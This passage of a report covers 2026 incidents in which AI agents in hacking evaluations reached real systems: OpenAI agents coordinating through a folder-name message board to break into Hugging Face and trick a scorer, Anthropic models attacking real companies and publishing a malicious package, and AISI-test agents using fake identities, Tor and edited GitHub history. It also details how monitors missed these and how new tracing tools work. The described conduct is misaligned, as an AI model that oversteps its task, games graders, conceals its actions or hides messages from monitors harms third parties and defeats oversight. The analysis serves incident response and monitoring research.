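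OpenAI says that the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at this time. Yet responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. This information had apparently not reached the leaders, who were dealing with what looked like an ordinary security breach. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

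OpenAI's two accounts of these warnings differ slightly. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI released the same day, says they "should have".

### Messages in the names of folders

The rebuild removed the notes, but the research model that would lead the attack had been in training while the first board existed. On 8 July, agents running on this model found a new way to communicate. They created folders in the repository and used the folder names as messages.

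An agent started the main board after concluding that its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents using the same repository, so it created a folder and used the folder's name to ask them for help. METR puts this message at about 23:00 UTC, while OpenAI puts the first write to the new board at 16:01. Both are probably right, because the agent had discovered seven hours before its message that it could create folders, and had made some as tests. The repository stored test folders and messages in the same way, so only the agent's transcript shows when it started trying to communicate.

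Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The agents asked each other questions, handed out assignments and shared ways to cheat. They also developed rules for using shared resources, such as posting "HOLD" to ask others to wait.

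On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that had been exposed online and posted them on the board. The same agent broke into Hugging Face's systems early the next morning, and other agents soon followed. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

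More than a thousand agents could therefore see the board, and many of them recognised that the attack was outside their task. According to OpenAI, a few refused to take part, including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical". But METR found no agent that tried to tell a person. In about 1,300 transcripts, it found only three to six agents that considered doing so. One decided that reporting the exposed credentials wasn't its task, and another thought it had no way to report what it had seen.

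### Why no single transcript showed the group

OpenAI had transcripts of these runs, including the agents' reasoning, which was often frank. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one agent wrote. Anyone who read that transcript would have learned about the board. But OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which scan agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these evaluations.

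Spot checks by people could easily have missed the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most of them never used it. If there were 30,000 agents, 4% of the transcripts would involve the board, and someone who read 20 at random would have a 44% chance (0.96<sup>20</sup>) of seeing none of them. Many of these transcripts were also millions of tokens long.

A reader who did find one of them would still not have known how large the group was. Each record covered only part of what happened:

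| Record | Holder | What it showed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's transcript | OpenAI | The agent's reasoning and the messages it wrote and read | Which runs the messages it read came from, and how many agents took part |
| The repository's contents | OpenAI | Most of the messages, with times | Which run each message came from, and the reasoning behind it |
| Security alerts | OpenAI | Unusual activity on the network or in accounts | What the agents had told each other |
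| Hugging Face's event log | Hugging Face | What the agents did on its servers | The discussion on OpenAI's message board |

The repository did not reliably show who had written a message. Agents on the first board shared a login, and agents on the second could create folders without logging in. They signed messages with names they had chosen, and had trouble telling each other apart. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began adding cryptographic signatures so that others could check who had sent a message. At least 19 agents did so, in 429 messages.

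The messages were also hard to spot among the repository's other contents. The part that held the main board contained about 20 million files and folders when OpenAI copied it. About 1.2 million had the prefix that agents used for messages, but most of these were fragments, because agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to fit them into folder names. METR identified about 6,000 files and about 63,000 other messages, and could decode about 4,500 of the files. A tool that scanned packages for harmful code would probably have missed all of this, because it would examine the contents of files and folders, not their names.

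Following the messages from one run to another required comparing transcripts. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. The first agent's transcript shows that the message changed its mind, but an investigator would also need the second agent's transcript to find out why it gave the order.

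The group's structure was even harder to see. One agent with a large budget did much of the coordinating, and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work traceable to this coordinator, sometimes through other agents. The coordinator's name began with "PHASEONE", after the program it had to attack. METR's investigators first thought the word referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects. They realised it was an agent's name only on their third visit, when they had a much fuller set of transcripts.

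The agents were sometimes confused too. The one that started the main board apparently thought many others had discovered messaging at the same time, and did not fully understand that they were following its example.

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face had no access to the board or the agents' reasoning, so it had to work from its own servers' records. It uses language models to separate real warnings from everyday noise in its security data. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company discovered the attack when this system connected several signals. It locked the agents out on 13 July, two days after the first break-in, and announced the intrusion on 16 July.

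Hugging Face had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what had happened. It correctly concluded that the intrusion was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", as reported in Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). But it did not know whose agents were responsible. On 20 July, Axios was still referring to "the attacker's agents", as though someone had sent them deliberately.

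OpenAI had much fuller records of the same events, including the agents' plans, but Hugging Face detected the attack about a week earlier because it had software reading its records as they came in. Hugging Face was also looking for intruders on systems that should have had none, while OpenAI was running a test in which agents were supposed to hack.

The two companies were in contact before either knew of the connection. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI already had transcripts in which its own agents discussed the attack, and searching for "Hugging Face" would probably have found some of them. But it had no particular reason to suspect its agents.

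OpenAI began investigating two days later because of a different attack, in which agents were breaking into its own research systems. A security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained control of more of OpenAI's systems. One group of agents, running on a different internal model, used material that agents in the earlier attack had left in the repository. Messages and files there could remain after the runs that produced them ended, so stopping one set of agents did not prevent later ones from using its work.

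On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so it could replace the credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same account and the network name of OpenAI's repository in its own investigation. Willison (2026) called the discovery through the credentials his favourite detail of the case in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

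The two companies had no shared trace ID to link their investigations, so they relied on details that happened to appear in both: the stolen credentials, the third-party account and the repository's network name. If the agents had not kept copies of the credentials, the companies might have taken longer to make the connection.

In its first statement the next day, OpenAI (2026) announced its role and acknowledged that Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its own systems and had already begun reconstructing it when the two teams made contact. Hugging Face published a technical timeline a week later. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) described the timeline as extremely detailed and noted that OpenAI had still not fully explained how its agents had escaped.

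### Putting the transcripts together

The investigators from METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. At first, they had about 80 transcripts and part of the message board. OpenAI soon gave them about 200 more transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems.

To test how complete this set was, METR took 100 random messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR found the transcripts for only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

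For the third visit, OpenAI instead searched for every run that mentioned the place where the main board was stored. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had, bringing METR's total to about 1,300. METR repeated its test with 100 new messages and traced 99 to agents in the set. This search was therefore much more effective than searching for signs of what the agents had done, but it was possible only because the investigators already knew where the board was.

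They also had to work out the order of events. The transcripts had approximate start and end times, but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. METR therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen a clock, for example by running a command that displays the date, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw the time *t*<sub>a</sub> at position *a* in its transcript and *t*<sub>b</sub> at position *b*, the estimated time of an action at position *k* was

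*t*<sub>k</sub> = *t*<sub>a</sub> + (*t*<sub>b</sub> − *t*<sub>a</sub>) × (*k* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*).

For example, if the agent saw 10:00 at position 100 and 10:20 at position 140, METR would date an action at position 110 to 10:05. When METR hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them this way, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. The test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster together and estimates are less reliable where known times are sparse. Ordinary tracing software would have made these estimates unnecessary.

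The reconstruction changed the explanation of the attack. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI said that all the evidence suggested its models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. It had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They labelled about 60% as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and around 30% as mainly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. METR did not check these labels carefully and considered the two motives hard to separate, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

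METR says that most of the transcripts lacked a small amount of activity, partly because sandboxes had reset and some records ended early. It estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Agents also communicated elsewhere, including in other parts of the repository and through datasets on Hugging Face, though apparently much less. METR found small-scale tampering in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, whereas OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see.

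The investigators could not read all this material, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive.

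GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. METR did not notice any analyst lying, but it was not confident that it would have. The total number of messages is probably reliable, because METR could count them in the copy of the board. The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement of each agent's behaviour, and it includes agents that only helped prepare the attack, for instance by looking for exposed credentials.

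### Whether OpenAI's new monitoring would have caught it

By August, OpenAI required chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or evaluations. For its most capable models, the requirement covered all other tool use as well. The monitors check the agents' reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

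OpenAI claims that if this system had been running in July, it would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. The dates make this plausible. An agent first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the page would have had to come before 04:38 on 10 July. The first message on the main board appeared more than 29 hours before that deadline. Agents had also reached the internet early on 8 July, and the monitor might have caught that even sooner.

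The monitor would also have had many chances to catch an agent using the board. In the first three hours, 53 agents posted. If the monitor had only a 5% chance of catching each one, its chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.95<sup>53</sup>, or about 93%. This assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent. If it failed to recognise folder names as messages, it could miss all 53. However, it would also have the agents' reasoning, in which many of them described the board in plain words.

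The claim's main weakness is that OpenAI made it with hindsight. For its retrospective reviews, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. If the deployed system includes those improvements, it should do well on this incident, but that would be weak evidence of how it would have done without them or how it will do on a different incident. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

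A model searching transcripts can easily overlook something unfamiliar. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol search all the transcripts for communication outside the main board. It found several other channels but missed one, in which agents left messages in the descriptive fields attached to stored files. METR found that channel only through a separate search for agents trying to delete or edit messages.

OpenAI also does not say how often its monitors raise false alarms. If 30,000 agents were running and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have 300 false alerts to check, and an early warning about the message board could get lost among them. OpenAI could make its claim much more convincing by publishing its false alarm rate and the result of testing an unmodified monitor on the July transcripts.

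Even a timely page might not have stopped the attack. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, responders received an alert and correctly identified the message board, but the evaluation continued. The new rule could have changed that decision, because the responders knew the alert was genuine. But they would have been expected to pause the run only if OpenAI had classed the alert as one of the most severe. In August, OpenAI was still working out which behaviours would require which response, and its list of behaviours to cover included unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs.

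## Anthropic's late discovery of incidents in its stored transcripts

OpenAI's responders read enough to recognise the agents' message board and then let the evaluation continue. Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems during security exercises, but nobody at Anthropic had read the transcripts, which stayed in storage for up to seven months. Anthropic began searching them in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face.

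Almost all the evidence comes from Anthropic, which published a first account on 30 July and a longer one in September that contradicts part of the first.

### Seven runs that reached real systems

The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a secret string, the flag. Irregular, an outside company, built the practice environments. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access and set no limits on where they could look for the flag. However, a misconfiguration had left an internet connection open. Neither company knew this, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

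Anthropic has found four incidents, which comprise seven runs:

| Model | Runs | What the model did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, and copied users' data | In the most closely studied run, the company's server stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software, and got into a security company's database | The session timed out |
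| Internal research model | 1 | Lost contact with its practice target, looked for others online and broke into a real company's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Got into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information | The model used up its token budget |

The Opus 4.7 runs did the most damage. The model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and in one run it deleted a user's account. PyPI's automatic defences removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, but it had already run on 15 outside systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them.

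The Opus 4.6 model had accidentally made its practice target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times, so anyone watching the run would have had eight chances to notice that something was wrong.

Each model worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents. However, while Opus 4.7 was inside the real company's system, it found accounts that earlier intruders had created. Anthropic suspects those intruders were other AI agents. If so, agents in separate runs were leaving traces in an outside company's database that other agents could find.

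### Three searches

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The earliest dated from April. On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations. It reached two of them at first, and neither had noticed anything.

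To get results quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It contained the Opus 4.6 incident, which had happened in January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many evaluations unrelated to hacking, records from training, and the logs of sub-agents. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as severe.

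This result is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to test the scan well. A scan with an 80% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four 41% of the time (0.8<sup>4</sup>).

### The arithmetic of rare events

Seven runs among 9.2 million flagged transcripts is about one per 1.3 million. This rate doesn't measure how often Claude misbehaves, because Anthropic deliberately included many transcripts in which such an incident was unlikely. The July review is a better guide. Six of its 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, were part of an incident.

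Nobody could find such runs by reading every transcript. If each of the 141,006 runs took ten minutes to read, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need nearly 12 years, or about 23,500 hours, and would come across an affected run about once every two years. Ten minutes is optimistic, since the runs in these incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. The Mythos 5 transcript alone contains 1,881 actions.

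Checking a sample of transcripts would not have helped much either. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally ran automated checks on only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If it had picked 1% of the 141,006 runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six affected runs would have been 1 − 0.99<sup>6</sup>, or about 6%. With a 10% sample, the chance would have been 47%, and the automated check would still have had to detect the incident in the transcript.

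A program can read everything, but someone then has to check its false alarms. If a program caught every affected run and wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 of the others, it would raise about 9,200 false alarms and seven real ones among the 9.2 million transcripts. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take more than 1,500 hours. Among the 141,006 runs, it would raise about 141 false alarms and six real ones, which one person could check in about three working days.

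Knowing which runs could have reached the internet saves most of the work of searching. But Anthropic's list of those runs was incomplete, so it missed the January incident. A wider search relies less on such a list, but much more on the accuracy of the program that reads the transcripts.

### What would have revealed the open connection

In its July account, Anthropic says it could have found the problem sooner by checking every route to the internet before the evaluations began and by monitoring the evaluations' logs in real time. It adds that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic says such measures could have prevented the incidents or at least made them less likely.

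Checking the network logs would probably have been the easiest of these. The exercises were supposed to be offline, so any traffic to an outside address, apart from the connection to the model, was a sign of a fault. A simple program could have flagged it without understanding what the model was trying to do. By contrast, someone reading the transcripts had to tell whether the model was attacking a real company or a fictional one, because attacking was its task.

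How much an early alert would have helped depends on the incident. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at its 30th action and published the package at around its 1,400th, so an alert at first contact would have given staff plenty of time to end the run. Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its practice target before it found the real company, and about 25 actions later it was downloading users' email addresses. If it made no outside connection before finding the company, a person would have had very little time to respond, and probably only a monitor that blocked actions automatically would have helped.

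By the end of August, Anthropic had deployed a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before the harness runs it, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked outside organisations to monitor their runs continuously when they test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

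### Why Anthropic changed its account

After Anthropic found the transcripts, it was still unclear what had happened in them. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of a simulation, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The evidence was the models' chains of thought, which often described the internet as simulated.

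In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. Researchers had by then run experiments on the same transcripts.

In one experiment, the researchers showed each tool result from the Mythos 5 run to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run itself, the model clearly identified such evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but something in the context of the run made it interpret that evidence differently.

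The researchers also restarted the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. When they added signs that the systems were real, the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. This suggests that a mistaken belief that the systems were simulated was not the main cause. The model reliably abandoned its original route only when a tool result included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

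Reminders also had a limited effect. When the researchers told Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model tended to continue with whatever it was already doing.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It does not conclude that Mythos 5 was lying. Its tools for examining the model's internal activity found weak signs of unstated doubt, but one of them can produce false explanations, and Anthropic considers the results inconclusive. The replays are also limited because another model simulated some of the tool results and language models graded most of the behaviour.

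In July, Anthropic had been somewhat reassured that the internal research model, its newest, stopped by itself when it realised that its target was real. But when researchers replayed the run from that moment as part of the experiments, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. The transcript accurately recorded that the model had stopped, but a reader couldn't tell from it that stopping was unusual.

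Anthropic says such a model might still stop eventually. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each block of ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. But if its decisions across blocks were closely related, a model that carried on once might carry on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that the company was real but treated the matching name and its ability to reach the site from the exercise as permission to attack. In replays, adding a record showing that the business was long established made almost no difference. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model interacted with the site from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining interactions only involved reading. An explicit note from the operator cut the share to zero.

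METR is investigating all four incidents independently. It has access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks. As of early December 2026, METR had not published its findings. In October, it published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but this review was less extensive and was based only on the company's August report on the risks from its models.

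### A monitor that accepted the model's reasoning

Anthropic tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The table shows the share of each model's actions or turns that the monitors would have flagged or blocked.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against hacking in released models | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
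| Auto mode | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Flagged the incident; no rate given |
| Offline monitor without the model's reasoning | About 50% | Not given | None |

A single flagged turn is enough to end a run, so the filters would have ended all three almost at once. They would also have ended any other hacking exercise, because the instructions alone triggered them. When Anthropic ran the filters on only the models' actions, they flagged many that came before the model had reached the internet. Evaluators turn such filters off because the tests could not run with them on.

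Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, checks each action before it runs. It would have blocked most of what Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 did. It did much worse on the internal research model, possibly because that run looked like an ordinary exercise and auto mode has instructions not to block those. An agent can try something else after a block. In a small number of replays, Mythos 5 often tried similar actions, and auto mode blocked those too.

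The offline monitor reads transcripts after the fact, mainly to detect sabotage, but Anthropic also relies on it to detect unusually reckless behaviour. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying of the four. The model repeatedly described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, which led the monitor to classify the activity as harmless. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

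Hiding the reasoning does not always help, however. The monitor caught the internal research model only because that model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it in its reasoning. When the reasoning was hidden, the monitor flagged nothing. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raised an alert. This would have caught all three incidents, but it would cost more and probably produce more false alarms.

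The scan of 481 million transcripts could have the same weakness, because Claude did the second round of reading. The scan identified the Mythos 5 run, so its instructions were evidently better suited to this kind of incident than the offline monitor's. But nobody knows whether it would have recognised an incident where the model argued more convincingly.

Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch these behaviours, but it built them after the incidents, so this result benefits from hindsight, as does OpenAI's claim about its own monitoring.

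### Unauthorised actions in the UK institute's tests

While Anthropic was reviewing its transcripts, one of its models was acting without permission in another organisation's tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. From 25 to 28 July, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

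The worst of these actions was an agent's attempt to get a malicious change accepted into open-source software on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says several attempts came close to succeeding.

AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters to measure the models' full capabilities. It had not told the agents to avoid contacting outsiders. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the scope of the task. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt cannot fully explain the incident.

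AISI discovered the incident much faster than Anthropic discovered its own. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. There were only 122 runs, so they could then review all of them, which would take about 20 hours at ten minutes each.

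The alert came from general network monitoring, and AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Internet access was allowed, so an outside connection was not suspicious in itself, although it would have been in Anthropic's exercises. The agent stood out because it used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. If it had used an ordinary connection throughout, AISI might have taken longer to notice.

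Some of the evidence was on GitHub, where the agents could change it. When someone publicly questioned the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anyone who saw only the edited page could have been misled, but AISI could review the agent's run. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used those accounts, so separate runs interacted, as they had on OpenAI's message board.

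AISI and Anthropic published further analyses on 23 October. AISI (2026) investigated how alignment failures had contributed to the incident, and reported extensive work on sandboxing and monitoring since July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests.

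XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about why newer models behaved better. The models may have benefited from improved training, or they may have detected that they were being tested. In simulated exercises that Anthropic ran in September, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when their output correctly identified the environment as fake, so the test gives limited evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

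In August, AISI was also auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. At the end of the month, METR (2026) said an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. METR promised a more detailed update, which matters because Anthropic's initial scan had missed an incident.

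## What a monitor of interactions has to capture, and what it costs

OpenAI, Anthropic and METR all reconstructed events from transcripts, and often had to infer who had sent a message or when an agent had acted. Besides transcripts, a monitor of interactions needs a record of each event, detailed enough to link it to events in other agents' records.

### One record for each event

The record should include which agent instance (one running copy of an agent) acted, when, for whom, and with what permission. It should also include which resource the instance acted on, which version it read, what it changed, and which earlier event caused the action. The table shows these fields for the chair quote in the first section, where the drafting agent read the old price of $80 and the pricing agent changed it to $95 a minute later.

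| Field | Event 41 | Event 42 | Event 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent instance | Drafting agent, session d19 | Pricing agent, session p07 | Drafting agent, session d19 |
| User and permission | Sales manager; may read prices | Sales manager; may edit prices | Sales manager; may write quotes |
| Resource | Price file | Price file | Quote |
| Version read | 7 | None | None |
| Change | None | Chair price from $80 to $95, creating version 8 | New quote for $4,000 |
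| Cause | Event 12, the request for a quote | Event 11, the request for a price | Event 41 |
| Time | 10:02:10 | 10:03:10 | 10:04:00 |

A short program could find the fault in these records without a language model. It would trace the cause of the quote back to event 41 and find that the drafting agent had read version 7 of the price file. It would then look up the latest version at 10:04:00, which was version 8. The quote therefore relies on an outdated read, which the drafting agent's transcript could not have shown.

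The program would also raise an alarm if the pricing agent had changed only the price of a desk, unless the program checked which entry had changed. The cause field is less certain than the others because a harness can record what text was in the model's context but not which parts the model used. It may therefore have to list every earlier read as a possible cause.

The same fields would reveal other faults. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) lists failures between agents, including message storms, in which agents flood each other with messages, and endless delegation, in which an agent keeps passing work to sub-agents until the system reaches a limit. A program could detect a storm by counting events per minute, and endless delegation by counting the delegations that led to an event.

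*Agent Flight Recorder* by Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describes a similar record with eight fields. The record also covers which safety rules the software checked, whether a person approved the action and which version of the agent's code was running. In a simulated attack, the researchers looked for the safety check that had evaluated a harmful command. A text search of ordinary logs returned 79 matches, of which one was right, while a search by field returned only the right one. They wrote both the attack and the searches, so the advantage may be smaller in a real investigation.

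Existing logs often lack some of these fields. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* found that most logging methods record what an agent did, but fewer record its permissions or how its actions connect to those of other agents. Draft standards have gaps too. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, examined a September 2026 draft on agent identity from the IETF, which sets internet standards. The draft's minimum audit record includes the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. Under this minimum, a record of event 42 might show that the pricing agent asked to edit a file, but not that the new price was $95.

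### Three places to record

A company can record events inside the harness, at the shared resource, or in the operating system or network. Each place gives a different view of the same event.

| Place | What it records well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The agent, its user, its tool calls and any visible reasoning | What a script does after the agent starts it; changes that other agents make |
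| Shared resource | Every read and write, in order, with versions | Why the agent acted; anything that happens elsewhere |
| Operating system or network | Files, programs and connections, whichever tool the agent used | The purpose of an action; what happens on other companies' machines |

Most of the methods in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* record from inside the agent's software, where the most context is available. A smaller group records from outside it, and only a few methods do both.

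Monitoring the shared resource is most useful when many agents interact. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board had 719,400, too many to watch separately. If all the messages pass through one store, a single sensor can record them. The store can also timestamp every event with the same clock, whereas METR had to estimate times from the agents' transcripts.

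OpenAI's repository was such a store, but it did not reliably show who had written each message. A sensor at the resource can therefore attribute messages reliably only if each agent has a separate identity. The sensor also covers only that resource, so a company that records only its official message services could miss the next unofficial board. Recording writes to everything that more than one agent can reach would be safer.

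### How AgentSight joins a model's traffic to system calls

A sensor in the operating system can record what an agent's scripts do, but it has to connect those actions to the model's decisions. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) built *AgentSight* to do this on Linux. It uses eBPF, a feature that lets small, checked programs run inside the system's core, so developers don't have to change the agent. It works in four steps:

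1. It copies the messages between the agent and its model just before the agent's software encrypts them, or just after it decrypts them.
2. It records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network.
3. It links the two using three clues: whether the agent's process started the program that made the call, whether the call came within 100–500 milliseconds of a model response, and whether details such as file names match.
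4. It sends the linked events to another language model, which looks for suspicious behaviour and explains what it finds.

If the pricing agent's model replied with a command to edit the price file, and a program started by the agent opened that file 200 milliseconds later, the matching file, the program's link to the agent and the timing would all connect the edit to the reply.

Zheng and colleagues ran an agent on three programming tasks, three times each with and without AgentSight. The tool slowed the agent by 0.4% to 4.9%, or 2.9% on average. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on their own tasks and measured a slowdown of 1.7% to 4.5%, also averaging 2.9%.

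In one case study, an agent building a program read a web page with hidden instructions to send a file of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37 linked ones, and the second model recognised the attack. In another, AgentSight recorded 3,153 events from six agents working on the same code, which showed the agents delaying each other by locking files. These cases show that the method can work, but not how often it links the wrong events.

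Bao and colleagues identified cases that AgentSight would miss. An agent might write a harmful script and set the system's scheduler to run it every hour. AgentSight would ignore the script because the scheduler started it, not the agent's process. The delay would also be far longer than half a second. In a second case, one session wrote a malicious instruction into a file of standing guidance for agents, and a later session read the file and obeyed. AgentSight could observe both sessions but not connect them, because the file was their only link.

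Their own tool, AgentLoupe, gives each new request to a model a label and attaches that label to the files, programs and connections the agent then uses. Anything that opens a labelled file gets the same label, even days afterwards. This connected the events in both cases and increased running time by 4.5% to 8.0%. The researchers have not measured how often labels spread to unrelated activity or fail to reach related activity. Labels pass only from a writer to a later reader, so they would not link events 41 and 42 in the chair quote.

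Both tools work only on the agent's own machine, so an investigator who follows a task into another company's systems still has to rely on trace context.

An operating-system sensor records only actions unless it also captures the model's messages. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models more often evaded monitors given only their actions, so this weakness may become more serious.

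### What an agent identifier proves

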